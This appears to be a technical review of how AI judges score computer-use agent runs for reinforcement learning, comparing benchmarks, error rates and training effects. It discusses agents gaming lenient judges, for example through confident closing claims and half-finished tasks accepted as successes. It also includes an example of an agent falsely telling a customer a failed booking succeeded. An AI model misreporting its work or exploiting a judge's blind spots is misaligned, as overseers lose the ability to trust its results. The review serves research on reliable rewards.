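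Xue and colleagues also introduced WebJudge, which extracts the key points that the task requires, selects the screenshots that matter for them, and then gives a verdict. For a request to find a blue cotton shirt in size M, the key points would be the color, material and size. The agent might set the size filter halfway through the run, and selecting screenshots keeps that evidence without giving the model every screen. In OpenWebRL's comparison on AgentRewardBench, the small version, WebJudge-7B, was stricter than any prompted judge in the table above, with higher precision and lower recall.

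*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared WebJudge with ZeroGUI's voting judge on 500 desktop tasks attempted by Qwen3-VL-Plus. WebJudge agreed with experts on 90.0% of runs, with an F1 score of 77.3%. The voting judge agreed with them on 76.6%, with an F1 score of 66.5%.

These figures imply that WebJudge correctly accepted 85 runs and made 50 errors, while the voting judge correctly accepted 116 and made 117 errors. If both judged the same runs, WebJudge must have missed at least 31 successes, and the voting judge must have accepted at least 98 failures, the kind of error unanimous voting was supposed to prevent. The experts checked the judges' verdicts rather than labeling the runs from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree with both judges.

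Bu and colleagues credit WebJudge's advantage to its separate stages and adapted the design for their own desktop system. One model uses the instruction and the first screenshot to list the states the task requires. A second describes what changed between each pair of consecutive screenshots, and a third compares these descriptions with the required states. The third model therefore doesn't have to interpret a long series of images, but it depends on the descriptions being right.

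### Expert labels for desktop runs

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, applies expert labeling to OSWorld. It contains 272 runs by seven agents, 139 successful and 133 failed. OSWorld already has checkers, but the team had people relabel the runs because it considered human labels more reliable. The definition of success is stricter than in AgentRewardBench, because a run fails if the agent completes the task but also makes an unwanted change that somebody would have to undo. A judge's agreement with human labels therefore depends on the definition of success the labelers were given.

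The experts also labeled 346 individual steps as correct if they raised the chance of completing the task and wrong if they lowered it. To make the test hard, the experts chose good steps that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable.

The team tested seven open-weight models with prompts from earlier projects. It gave equal weight to precision and negative predictive value (the share of rejected runs that actually failed) because reinforcement learning also uses rejected runs.

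| Judge | Precision | Negative predictive value | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent's World State Model | 70.0% | 52.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-4.5V with SEAgent's prompt | 82.9% | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| GLM-4.5V with ZeroGUI's prompt | 76.8% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| Three judges, majority vote | 81.6% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| Three judges, unanimous vote | 89.8% | 93.3% | 56.8% |

The World State Model's precision is close to what SEAgent reported, but here it accepted only a fifth of the successful runs. The team suspects that the model's training data, all from Chrome tasks, was too narrow.

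Changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for another. SEAgent's prompt has the model check for redundant steps and the first mistake, so the model tends to reject successful runs that have small flaws. Under ZeroGUI's prompt, the model judges only whether the task is done. The ensemble combines GLM-4.5V under both prompts with Qwen2.5-VL-32B under SEAgent's. It gives a verdict of success or failure only when all three agree, whereas ZeroGUI treats a split as a failure.

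Much of the ensemble's improvement comes from giving no verdict on difficult runs. It accepted 79 successful runs and 9 failed ones, compared with 120 and 27 under majority voting, and left 94 of the 272 runs without a verdict. For single steps, unanimous voting had 81.7% precision, compared with 69.5% for the most precise single judge, but it gave no verdict on 55% of steps.

In training, the system could discard those runs and collect more, but the discarded runs may be the ones the agent most needs to learn from. The team didn't test the ensemble in reinforcement learning. The 89.8% precision depends on a sample in which half the runs succeeded. With the same error rates, precision would be about 60% for an agent that succeeds 15% of the time.

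### Newer judges on the old labels

The finding that no judge reaches 70% precision is out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models on 292 of AgentRewardBench's labeled runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.3% precision and 54.3% recall, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning had 81.1% and 65.2%. Opus accepted only six failed runs, but it rejected 42 of the 92 successful ones. Its mix of errors is close to that of the checkers, which had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall on the full test set.

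These results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 table. Subramanian left out runs that the experts were unsure about, which makes the test easier. But the judges received only shortened versions of the agent's reasoning and the final page's accessibility tree, without screenshots, so they may have rejected some successful runs because evidence was missing.

The judges also returned a probability of success, with 0.5 or more counting as acceptance, so part of the difference between them comes from the choice of threshold. At 0.5, Kev-4B, a small model that gives probabilities without written reasoning, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall. Raising its threshold until precision reached about 82% cut its recall to 29.3%. GPT-5.6 accepted more than twice as many successes at about the same precision, so the larger model is better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter.

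## Why judges accept failed runs: OSReward

Most of the measurements so far cover a single platform, and many reuse runs from other projects. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected new runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu (a version of Linux) and Android, and tested 27 judges on them. Nearly all the judges were lenient. The researchers then used verdicts from the stronger judges to train a cheap one, OS-Shepherd.

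### Labeling 1,019 runs

Annotators explored the software and then wrote about 1,500 instructions. Other annotators removed the ambiguous and impossible ones, which left about 800. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these tasks, taking up to 100 steps. An automatic filter then discarded runs ruined by a CAPTCHA, a network fault or a frozen machine, so the remaining failures should be the agents' own.

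Three people independently labeled each of the remaining 1,128 runs. They read every screenshot, action and piece of reasoning, and wrote down the reasons for their verdict. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and decided the label together, instead of automatically using the majority's label. The review also removed 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures.

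The definition of success is strict. A run counts as a failure if the agent didn't find or check its answer in the environment, even if the answer is correct. The judges' prompt includes this rule.

Sun and colleagues also put together a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed, and chose them so that about 70% are failures. To build it, they reviewed 373 candidates again and found that 18, about 5%, had the wrong label. Those labels had already been through three readings and a first review, so a few wrong labels probably remain elsewhere in the collection.

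### The same score as always answering "fail"

Each judge receives the instruction, the text of every action, the agent's reasoning and the last five screenshots. It has no tools and can't look at anything else. These are the results for a few of the 27:

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard set | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
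| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Opus judges 198 of the 284 hard runs correctly. The hard set also contains 198 failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have the same accuracy, but it would never reward the agent. Balanced accuracy distinguishes this judge from Opus, because any judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

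The choice of measure also changes the ranking. GPT-5.2 has higher accuracy on the hard set than Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it rejects more runs, both successful and failed, and most of the hard runs are failures. On balanced accuracy, it is 14 points behind. Its strictness also doesn't make its rewards more reliable, since 45 of the 71 hard runs it accepts are failures (63%), compared with 108 of 186 (58%) for Sonnet.

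Opus accepts 60 successes and 60 failures on the hard set, so half of its rewards there would go to failed runs. On the other 735 runs, it is right about 97% of the time. About 60 of its 64 false successes are in the hard set. Sun and colleagues chose that set mainly from runs that people had disagreed about, so Opus, the best judge, seems to have trouble largely with the same runs that people do. These runs also have the least certain labels.

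Sun and colleagues describe 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a reward. But if an agent succeeds in 15% of its runs and the judge has Opus's error rates on the full set, about 41% of the rewarded runs would be failures.

### Accepting unfinished work

On average, the 27 judges accepted 23% of failed runs and rejected only 7% of successful ones. All but four judges were lenient. GPT-4o, which supplied Weblica's rewards, accepted 31% of the failed runs here, although it used a different prompt.

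Sun and colleagues had a strong model sort the wrong verdicts into six types, and people checked the results. Two-thirds of the errors were of one type, in which the agent stops short of the goal and the judge accepts the run anyway. In one example, the task required running `git status` in a terminal. The agent's account suggested that it had done so, but neither the command nor its output appeared on the screen. In another, the agent saved a spreadsheet in which a formula returned zero even though the source data were visibly nonzero, and the run looked complete.

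Sun and colleagues report that this type of false success was the most common error for every judge, accounting for at least 48% of its mistakes. Their recall figures contradict that claim for GPT-5.2, which wrongly rejected about 119 runs and wrongly accepted about 45, so false successes of every type make up little more than a quarter of its errors. The claim may well hold for the seven representative judges in the published breakdown.

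The judges accepted these runs even though their prompt warns that the action history "may incorrectly claim success or failure". So a general warning isn't enough. Sun and colleagues suggest making the judge explicitly verify that the task is complete, but leave this for future work.

### What moves a verdict

Sun and colleagues reran 12 of the judges, changing one part of the input at a time, to find out what the verdicts depend on.

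| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and the action text | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show different screenshots, or remove the marker on clicks | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Since every verdict is either right or wrong, these figures show how many flips went each way. Removing all the text turned about 15% of verdicts from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning turned about 6.7% from right to wrong and about 4.9% from wrong to right, so it changed many individual rewards but had little effect on accuracy.

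Sun and colleagues conclude that the judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a confident closing claim is enough to get a failed run accepted. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. Removing the action text, which is largely a log of clicks and typed words, caused most of the 7.2-point loss. That log is useful evidence, especially on the web, where the loss was several times larger. If an agent typed "dentist 98011" into a search box ten steps earlier, the log may be the judge's only record of it.

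If false claims caused the leniency, removing them should make the judge reject more failed runs. Average accuracy can't show this, because it also falls when the judge stops recognizing successful runs. Removing the agent's reasoning may still leave its closing claim in place, because on the web the final answer is an action.

The results also don't show that the judges ignore the screen, because every version of the input included the final screenshot. Sun and colleagues found that earlier screenshots from near the end of the run add little to the last one. A more direct test would leave a failed run unchanged and rewrite only its closing message. ZeroGUI's comparison comes closer to this, because it added the agent's text to the same screenshots and found more false successes.

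In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that the agent's reasoning mattered less to the judge's accuracy, and screenshots mattered more, than in Sun and colleagues' study. They had graduate students label 931 phone runs. When their judge received the actions and three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% with GPT-5-mini and made no difference with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Using 16 smaller screenshots and no reasoning raised accuracy to 91.2% with GPT-5-mini and 86.5% with Qwen. Wang and colleagues spread the screenshots over the whole run, while Sun and colleagues mostly varied the number taken from the end. This may be why only Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit from more screenshots.

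Some of the judges' leniency could come from missing evidence rather than misplaced trust in the agent. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's checkers, the false-positive rate was 20% on shorter runs and 37% on runs of more than 16 steps. They attribute this to the judges seeing only the final five screenshots, which can't confirm everything a long task requires. The checkers may have wrongly rejected some of these runs, but five screenshots are probably too few to show whether a 50-step task in several applications succeeded.

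Judges can also be lenient when they see no agent's account of the run. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, had people record themselves doing two closely related desktop tasks, then swapped the instructions. In one swapped pair, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, recolors it and exports the file correctly. The recordings contain screenshots and actions, but no agent's reasoning or claim of success.

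On the harder part of this benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 86% of the correct pairs but rejected only 47% of the mismatched ones. Qwen3.6-35B accepted 95% and rejected 44%. Both judges received the whole recording directly, so these errors can't be explained by a misleading closing message or missing earlier screenshots. The judges apparently failed to check competent-looking work against the details of the request. Judges probably make some errors of this kind on Sun and colleagues' failed runs too, in addition to any caused by the agent's own words.

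### Thinking longer, asking again and voting

Letting the judge reason for longer mainly helps weak judges. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8 points when Sun and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 0.4 from a higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 improved from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest, or about 14 more correct verdicts out of 1,019.

Subramanian found a similarly small effect on AgentRewardBench's runs, using a measure that doesn't depend on the judge's threshold. The measure is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. It was about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.91 without.

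Another remedy is to ask the same judge again. Sun and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same input with some randomness in their output, and 6 to 9% of the verdicts flipped. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the flips in each direction roughly canceled out. In training, however, each verdict is the reward for one run. If each verdict has an independent 7% chance of flipping, rerunning the judge on a GRPO group of five has about a 30% chance of changing at least one reward.

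Sun and colleagues note that changing the screenshots flipped no more verdicts than this randomness did. The comparison isn't exact, because they tested the changes with random sampling turned off. In that setting, a judge should usually return the same verdict for the same input, so the changes may have caused the flips.

Repeating the verdict also can't fix a mistake the judge makes every time, as ZeroGUI's unanimous voting suggested. Using different models should work better if their errors are independent. Three independent judges that were each right 89.7% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 97% of runs. But when Sun and colleagues combined the top three judges, the majority was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best of them.

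The judges' verdicts are too similar for voting to help more. The top judges agree with each other at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. At these accuracy levels, that implies two judges disagree on roughly 14% of runs and are both wrong on about 3%, three times as many as if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies makes little difference, since average kappa was 0.73 within model families and 0.71 between them.

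On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, and Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that better ways of combining verdicts might work. It would be misleading to read much into the figure, though, because a pool with one very lenient and one very strict judge will nearly always contain a correct verdict. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successes and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of the failures, so these two alone would provide a correct verdict on at least 95% of the runs. A judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would provide one on every run, but a combining method would still have to identify which verdict was correct.

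### OS-Shepherd: training on verdicts that agree

A training set can leave out doubtful runs, whereas voting has to produce a verdict for every run. Sun and colleagues left out such runs when they built OS-Shepherd-100K, a set of training examples for judges. They gathered runs from their own system and from open datasets, and had several strong judges score them using varying numbers of screenshots. They kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.

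This process started with 321,631 verdicts and produced about 100,000 training samples. The agreement filter kept about 85% of the runs. Each sample includes a judge's verdict and written reasoning, usually from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing several models' styles made early training unstable. If Gemini's verdict differed from the agreed label, the sample includes the reasoning of a judge that gave the agreed label.

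They then trained two judges from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts in 96,600 samples. This corrected most of the original models' leniency, but they still accepted many failed runs.

The second stage used GRPO on about 3,100 runs. Most were false successes that the model got wrong in its most likely answer but sometimes got right when sampled at random. GRPO needs this mix of right and wrong verdicts to learn from a run. The model judged each run eight times and received a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the agreed label, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format and 0 for a malformed answer. Sun and colleagues found that this stage made the judge stricter but not much better overall at distinguishing successes from failures.

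| Judge | Cost for all 1,019 runs | Accuracy, all runs | Balanced accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | 86.1% | 87.0% | 56.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 88.2% | 57.0% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
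| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | $1.36 | 76.7% | 79.4% | 39.4% | 55.9% |

The 9B judge comes close to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main source of its reasoning. Gemini scored 87.9% on all runs and 61.6% on the hard set. The 35B judge did about as well as the 9B judge on the full set, and its balanced accuracy on the hard set was 2.4 points higher. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Opus, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

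They also report that OS-Shepherd-9B beats every similarly priced judge on the hard set. This is true of raw accuracy, but on that measure Opus ties with a judge that always answers "fail". On balanced accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both beat OS-Shepherd-9B on the hard set and the full set, for less than a dollar more. Training raised the 9B model's raw accuracy on the hard set by nearly 21 points but its balanced accuracy by only 6, which means much of the improvement came from rejecting more runs in a set made up mostly of failures.

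That stricter balance can still be useful in a reward. On the full set, about 18% of the runs that OS-Shepherd-9B accepts are failures, compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and 35% for the untrained Qwen model. OS-Shepherd-9B's weights and training data are also open.

### What agreement can't filter out

Selecting runs by teacher agreement removes errors that only some of the teachers make. If Gemini accepts a failed run and Opus rejects it, the run is left out of the training set. But if every teacher accepts it, the run enters as a success, with a written explanation of why it succeeded. The filter cannot distinguish it from a real success, and adding more teachers helps only if at least one of them rejects the run.

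The second training stage doesn't solve this, because its rewards come from the same agreed labels. It can teach OS-Shepherd to reject a false success that its teachers recognize, but if they all miss one, OS-Shepherd will earn 0.1 instead of 1 for correctly rejecting it. The filter also drops the runs on which strong judges disagree, probably including many of the hardest. OS-Shepherd could still beat an individual teacher by learning what the teachers have in common and avoiding the mistakes peculiar to each.

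Wang and colleagues provide a rough lower estimate, for phones, of how often different judges accept the same failure. They ran five judging methods with GPT-5-mini and again with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and looked for runs that at least four of the five methods got wrong. With Qwen, there were 78 such runs, 71 of them failures that the judges had accepted. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48, most of them successes that the judges had rejected. Seventeen accepted failures were on both lists.

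Those 17 are about 4% of the failed runs in the collection, and an agreement filter that used these judges would probably label most of the 17 as successes. But the two models shared only a small part of their most persistent errors and tended to err in opposite directions, so combining them would remove many more wrong labels than it kept. OS-Shepherd's teachers are stronger and may share more or fewer mistakes. Sun and colleagues labeled the corpus without human annotation, so their main evidence that the labels are good is that the trained judges did well on the human-labeled benchmark.

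Correcting an error that all the teachers make would take labels from people or checkers. Even a few hundred labels on runs that all the teachers accepted would give some idea of how often they were wrong to accept, but fixing the judge might take many more examples of each kind of mistake.

### Learning a rubric from real outcomes

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes from programmatic checks to improve a judge's written instructions without changing the model. The method, RubricForge, starts with a general scoring rubric, which the judge applies to labeled runs. RubricForge then gives the model the runs it misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and the model rewrites the rubric to describe the signs it missed. The method keeps the version whose verdicts best match the labels on a separate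 set of runs. After that, the judge uses the fixed rubric without access to the outcomes.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on text-based tasks. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. The learned rubric has five criteria, one of which is that the agent actually fulfilled the request. In one airline run, the booking system returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The judge accepted this run when using the general rubric and rejected it when using the learned one.

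Of the 52 failed runs in the test, the judge accepted nine with the general rubric and six with the learned one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as many. The difference was not significant in their statistical test (p = 0.248). All three changed verdicts were corrections, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

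With either rubric, the judge accepted only two of the ten successful runs. With the learned rubric it accepted eight runs in total, so six of them were failures. Its scores also ranked successes above failures no better than chance, so the rubric seems to have made a poor judge slightly stricter. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the number of failures it accepted fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. Learning from outcomes is a reasonable idea, but this experiment is too small, and its judge too weak, to show whether it would help with screen-based agents.

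### Newer models and stricter judges

Some newer judges make the opposite mistake and reject too much correct work. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 rejected 44% of the correct pairs on the harder set when it received the whole recording at once. Giving it Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so that it could search the recording and open selected screenshots, raised its balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9%. The same kind of access lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 77.6% to 70.4%, so tools seem to help only models that can use them well.

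*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judges on finding the step where an agent run went wrong. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each found a mistake in 59 of 60 failed runs, but they also reported a mistake in each of the ten successful runs included as decoys. GPT-5.5 missed six failures and flagged only three decoys. Ten decoys are too few for a reliable error rate, and asking judges to look for a mistake may make them more likely to report one.

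The two GPT-6 models also chose exactly the same step in 52 of 57 runs, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 agreed with each other in 21. But both GPT-6 models were wrong about every decoy. A filter that relied on their agreement would have discarded all ten successes or labeled them as failures.

Newer judges still accept failures in some settings, however. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested three judges on code patches written by 35 agents for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. GPT-6 Sol's median false-positive rate across the agents was 40%, compared with about 66% for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

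The same judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent. After accounting for differences between tasks, false-positive rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. This result compares different coding agents, but if a similar pattern held while a single computer-use agent was being trained, a fixed judge would become less reliable as the agent improved.

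## What wrong verdicts do to training: OS-Themis

The harm a judge does in training depends on its error rates, on how often the agent succeeds, and on whether the judge errs at random or accepts the same kind of failure every time. Error rates measured on a fixed set of runs are therefore not a direct measure of that harm.

### Precision on easy and hard tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, and the judge has recall ρ and false-positive rate α. The judge correctly accepts a share pρ of all runs and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p)α, so its precision is

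precision = pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)α)

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, use this formula to argue that a judge should give up some recall if that removes enough false successes. Two invented judges show the effect:

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 10% success | Precision at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 20% | 33% | 82% |
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 64% | 94% |

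The strict judge misses twice as many real successes but accepts a quarter as many failures. That raises precision by 12 points when the agent succeeds half the time and by 31 points when it succeeds a tenth of the time, so strictness helps most on hard tasks.

More generally, if recall falls by δ and the false-positive rate falls by Δ, precision rises whenever ρΔ > αδ. Here the two sides are 0.135 and 0.02, so recall could fall much further and precision would still rise.

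### One false success in a group of eight

Suppose all eight runs in a GRPO group fail and the judge accepts one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the false success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38.

Such groups are common on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain no success. If the judges' errors are independent, the lenient judge would accept at least one failure in 83% of those groups, and the strict judge in 34%. So training reinforces only failures in about 36% of all groups under the lenient judge and 14% under the strict one.

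Rejecting a success usually does less damage than accepting a failure. If the judge rejects the only success in a group, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. But if it rejects one of two successes, the rejected run gets an advantage of −0.38, and training makes its correct actions less likely.

### How OS-Themis reaches a verdict

Li and colleagues designed OS-Themis to accept fewer failed runs as successes. They argue that a judge reading a whole run at once tends to count many small successes and overlook the one failure that decides the outcome. OS-Themis therefore splits the judging into four roles, each played by a prompted vision-language model.

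A selector first picks the steps that matter, called milestones, and writes down what should have changed at each. If the task is to take a photo, the milestones might be reaching the camera preview and capturing the picture. A verifier then compares the screenshots before and after each milestone and decides whether the agent reached it. If the agent didn't, the verifier explains what is missing.

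Next, a reviewer looks for gaps in this evidence, such as a missing milestone or a test that is too easy to pass. It must support each objection with something visible in the run. The selector and verifier then revise their work in response, until the reviewer has no more objections or the system reaches its round limit. A final judge reads the whole exchange and returns 1 or 0.

To test this, Li and colleagues assembled OmniGUIRewardBench, a set of 1,409 runs from phones, websites, Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The original benchmarks' checkers labeled 700 of the runs as successes and 709 as failures. The table shows false-positive rates calculated from these counts and the published precision and recall. It covers OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-235B in every role, and versions with one role removed or changed.

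| Version | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 59% |
| Reviewer gives suggestions instead of criticism | 88.7% | 86.4% | 10.9% | 47% |
| No reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 14.6% | 40% |
| No selector: verify every step | 79.7% | 88.9% | 22.4% | 31% |
| No verifier: assume milestones reached | 77.2% | 90.1% | 26.3% | 28% |
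| No final judge: every milestone must pass | 89.7% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 50% |

Adding the reviewer removed about 59 of 103 false successes, but also about 43 of 619 correct acceptances. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, which understates how much the reward would improve for an agent that usually fails.

The last row shows the limit of putting precision first. Its rule that every milestone must pass accepts only 35 of the 700 successes, because agents often make a mistake at some milestone and then recover. An agent trained on those verdicts would almost never get a reward.

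The labels come from checkers, so some of the about 45 false successes left in the full system may be correct runs that a checker rejected. OS-Themis's precision was also lower on AgentRewardBench, where Li and colleagues report a precision of at most 76.8%.

### Agents trained on OS-Themis

Li and colleagues trained two small agents with GRPO on 96 generated phone tasks, using groups of four runs. They compared OS-Themis with SEAgent's judge and a judge modeled on ZeroGUI's. These are the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld:

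| Source of the reward | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SEAgent's judge | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI-style judge, Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZeroGUI because the judge representing it receives only the last two screenshots, whereas Yang and colleagues' own judge receives every screenshot and requires four unanimous verdicts.

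Still, two rows come close to a direct test of trading recall for precision. The benchmark's rates imply 188 phone runs, 98 of them successful. The ZeroGUI-style judge accepted 88 of the successes and 23 of the failures, while OS-Themis with the much smaller 8B model accepted 77 successes and 6 failures. The stricter judge produced the better agent at both sizes. However, the gaps are only about six and two of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and the judges differ in more than strictness.

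Moving OS-Themis from the 8B model to the 235B one improved the agents' scores by only 0.4 and 1.3 points, so a small model seems to provide most of the benefit. None of these agents trained on programmatic rewards, so the table doesn't show how much a better reward could still add.

In a larger trial, Li and colleagues trained the 4B agent on 1,024 tasks, again with four runs each, and it reached 55.6%. They also used OS-Themis to filter 15,110 recorded phone runs. Training the two agents to imitate the accepted runs raised their success rates by 6.9 and 5.0 points, more than filtering with either of two simpler judges did. Training them to imitate all the runs made both agents worse.

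### BlueLM-GUI's stricter conditions

A second project changed its judge partway and measured the effect on the agent. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), by the phone maker vivo's AI lab, describes an agent trained on hundreds of real phones, with groups of eight runs. A language model reads each run and counts the subgoals the task needs and those the agent reached. The reward for the whole run is

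R = 0.5 · (reached / needed) + 0.5 · (needed / steps taken)

An agent that reaches all five subgoals of a task in ten steps receives a reward of 0.75. The second term is meant to discourage detours, but as written it rewards giving up early far too much. An agent that reached two of the five subgoals in two steps and then stopped would receive 1.45, so the implementation presumably caps this term.

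Partial credit doesn't protect training from a wrong verdict. Suppose eight runs deserve the same reward, but the judge credits one with an extra subgoal. That run's reward is only 0.1 higher, yet its advantage is again about 2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The lab's first judge made one overall decision per run and passed any run that met at least one of its conditions. The new judge checks each condition separately against a designated screenshot and requires all of them to hold. It also judges every run five times instead of once. Success on the lab's 150-task benchmark rose from 72.52% to 77.42%, or about seven tasks.

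The lab didn't test the two changes separately, and they address different errors. Requiring every condition to be met should stop the judge from accepting half-finished work. Repeated judging, like ZeroGUI's voting, removes only errors that vary from one reading to the next. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of accepting a failed run, a majority vote of five readings would accept it about 6% of the time.

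*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* attributes the gain to measuring the same goal more accurately, but gives no error rates for either judge in this comparison. Model judges also score the benchmark. A run counts as a success if all the judges agree that it succeeded, and experts decide only the cases where the judges disagree, so nobody reviews a failed run that every judge marks as a success.

### Random errors mainly slow learning

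If a judge's errors are random, its low precision is less alarming than it looks. The agent's average reward is

average reward = α + (ρ − α) · p

As long as ρ is greater than α, the agent can raise this average only by succeeding more often. Li and colleagues show that the expected policy-gradient update points in the same direction as with a perfect judge but is multiplied by ρ − α. That factor is 0.70 for the lenient judge and 0.75 for the strict one, so the agent would learn at nearly the same pace from either, despite their very different precision.

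GRPO changes this result somewhat, because it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected difference in advantage between a success and a failure is (ρ − α)/σ, where σ is that standard deviation. For the judges above, the differences are:

| Judge | At 10% success | At 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.3 | 2.0 |
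| Strict | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Lenient | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The choice between the two imperfect judges hardly matters on the easier task, but on the hard task the strict judge's signal is about 44% stronger.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random noise affects how fast the agent learns but not how well it eventually performs, provided ρ − α is positive. If ρ − α is zero, the agent learns nothing, and if it is negative, the agent gets worse. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping some of its rewards. Accuracy rose when ρ − α was positive and fell when it was negative. They didn't test computer-use agents.

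The equations also suggest that recall matters. Late in training, the failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the judge recognizes every success, but only in proportion to 1/t if it misses some. Strictness therefore seems most useful early on, while failures are common, and may become a handicap once the agent succeeds most of the time.

### Repeatable errors can reverse it

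Real judges are more consistent than the theory of random errors assumes. The theory treats every failed run as equally likely to fool the judge, but in OSReward's tests, the judges usually repeated their verdicts, and most of their errors were of one type.

Suppose that each round of filtered cloning makes the agent reproduce exactly the mix of runs accepted by the strict judge, which has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. In the first case, every failed run has a 5% chance of acceptance. In the second, the judge always accepts one kind of failure, such as a form the agent filled in but never submitted, and rejects all others. That kind initially makes up 5% of failures.

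| Agent's real success rate | Random errors | Repeatable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 64% | 64% |
| After round 2 | 97% | 59% |
| After round 3 | over 99% | 53% |

The two judges have the same error rates before training, so an ordinary validation test couldn't distinguish them. After one round in the second case, every remaining failure is an unsubmitted form, so the false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%. Because that is higher than the recall, further training makes the agent worse. Real agents don't copy their training data so exactly, but training still pushes them toward any kind of failure that the judge accepts more reliably than real successes.

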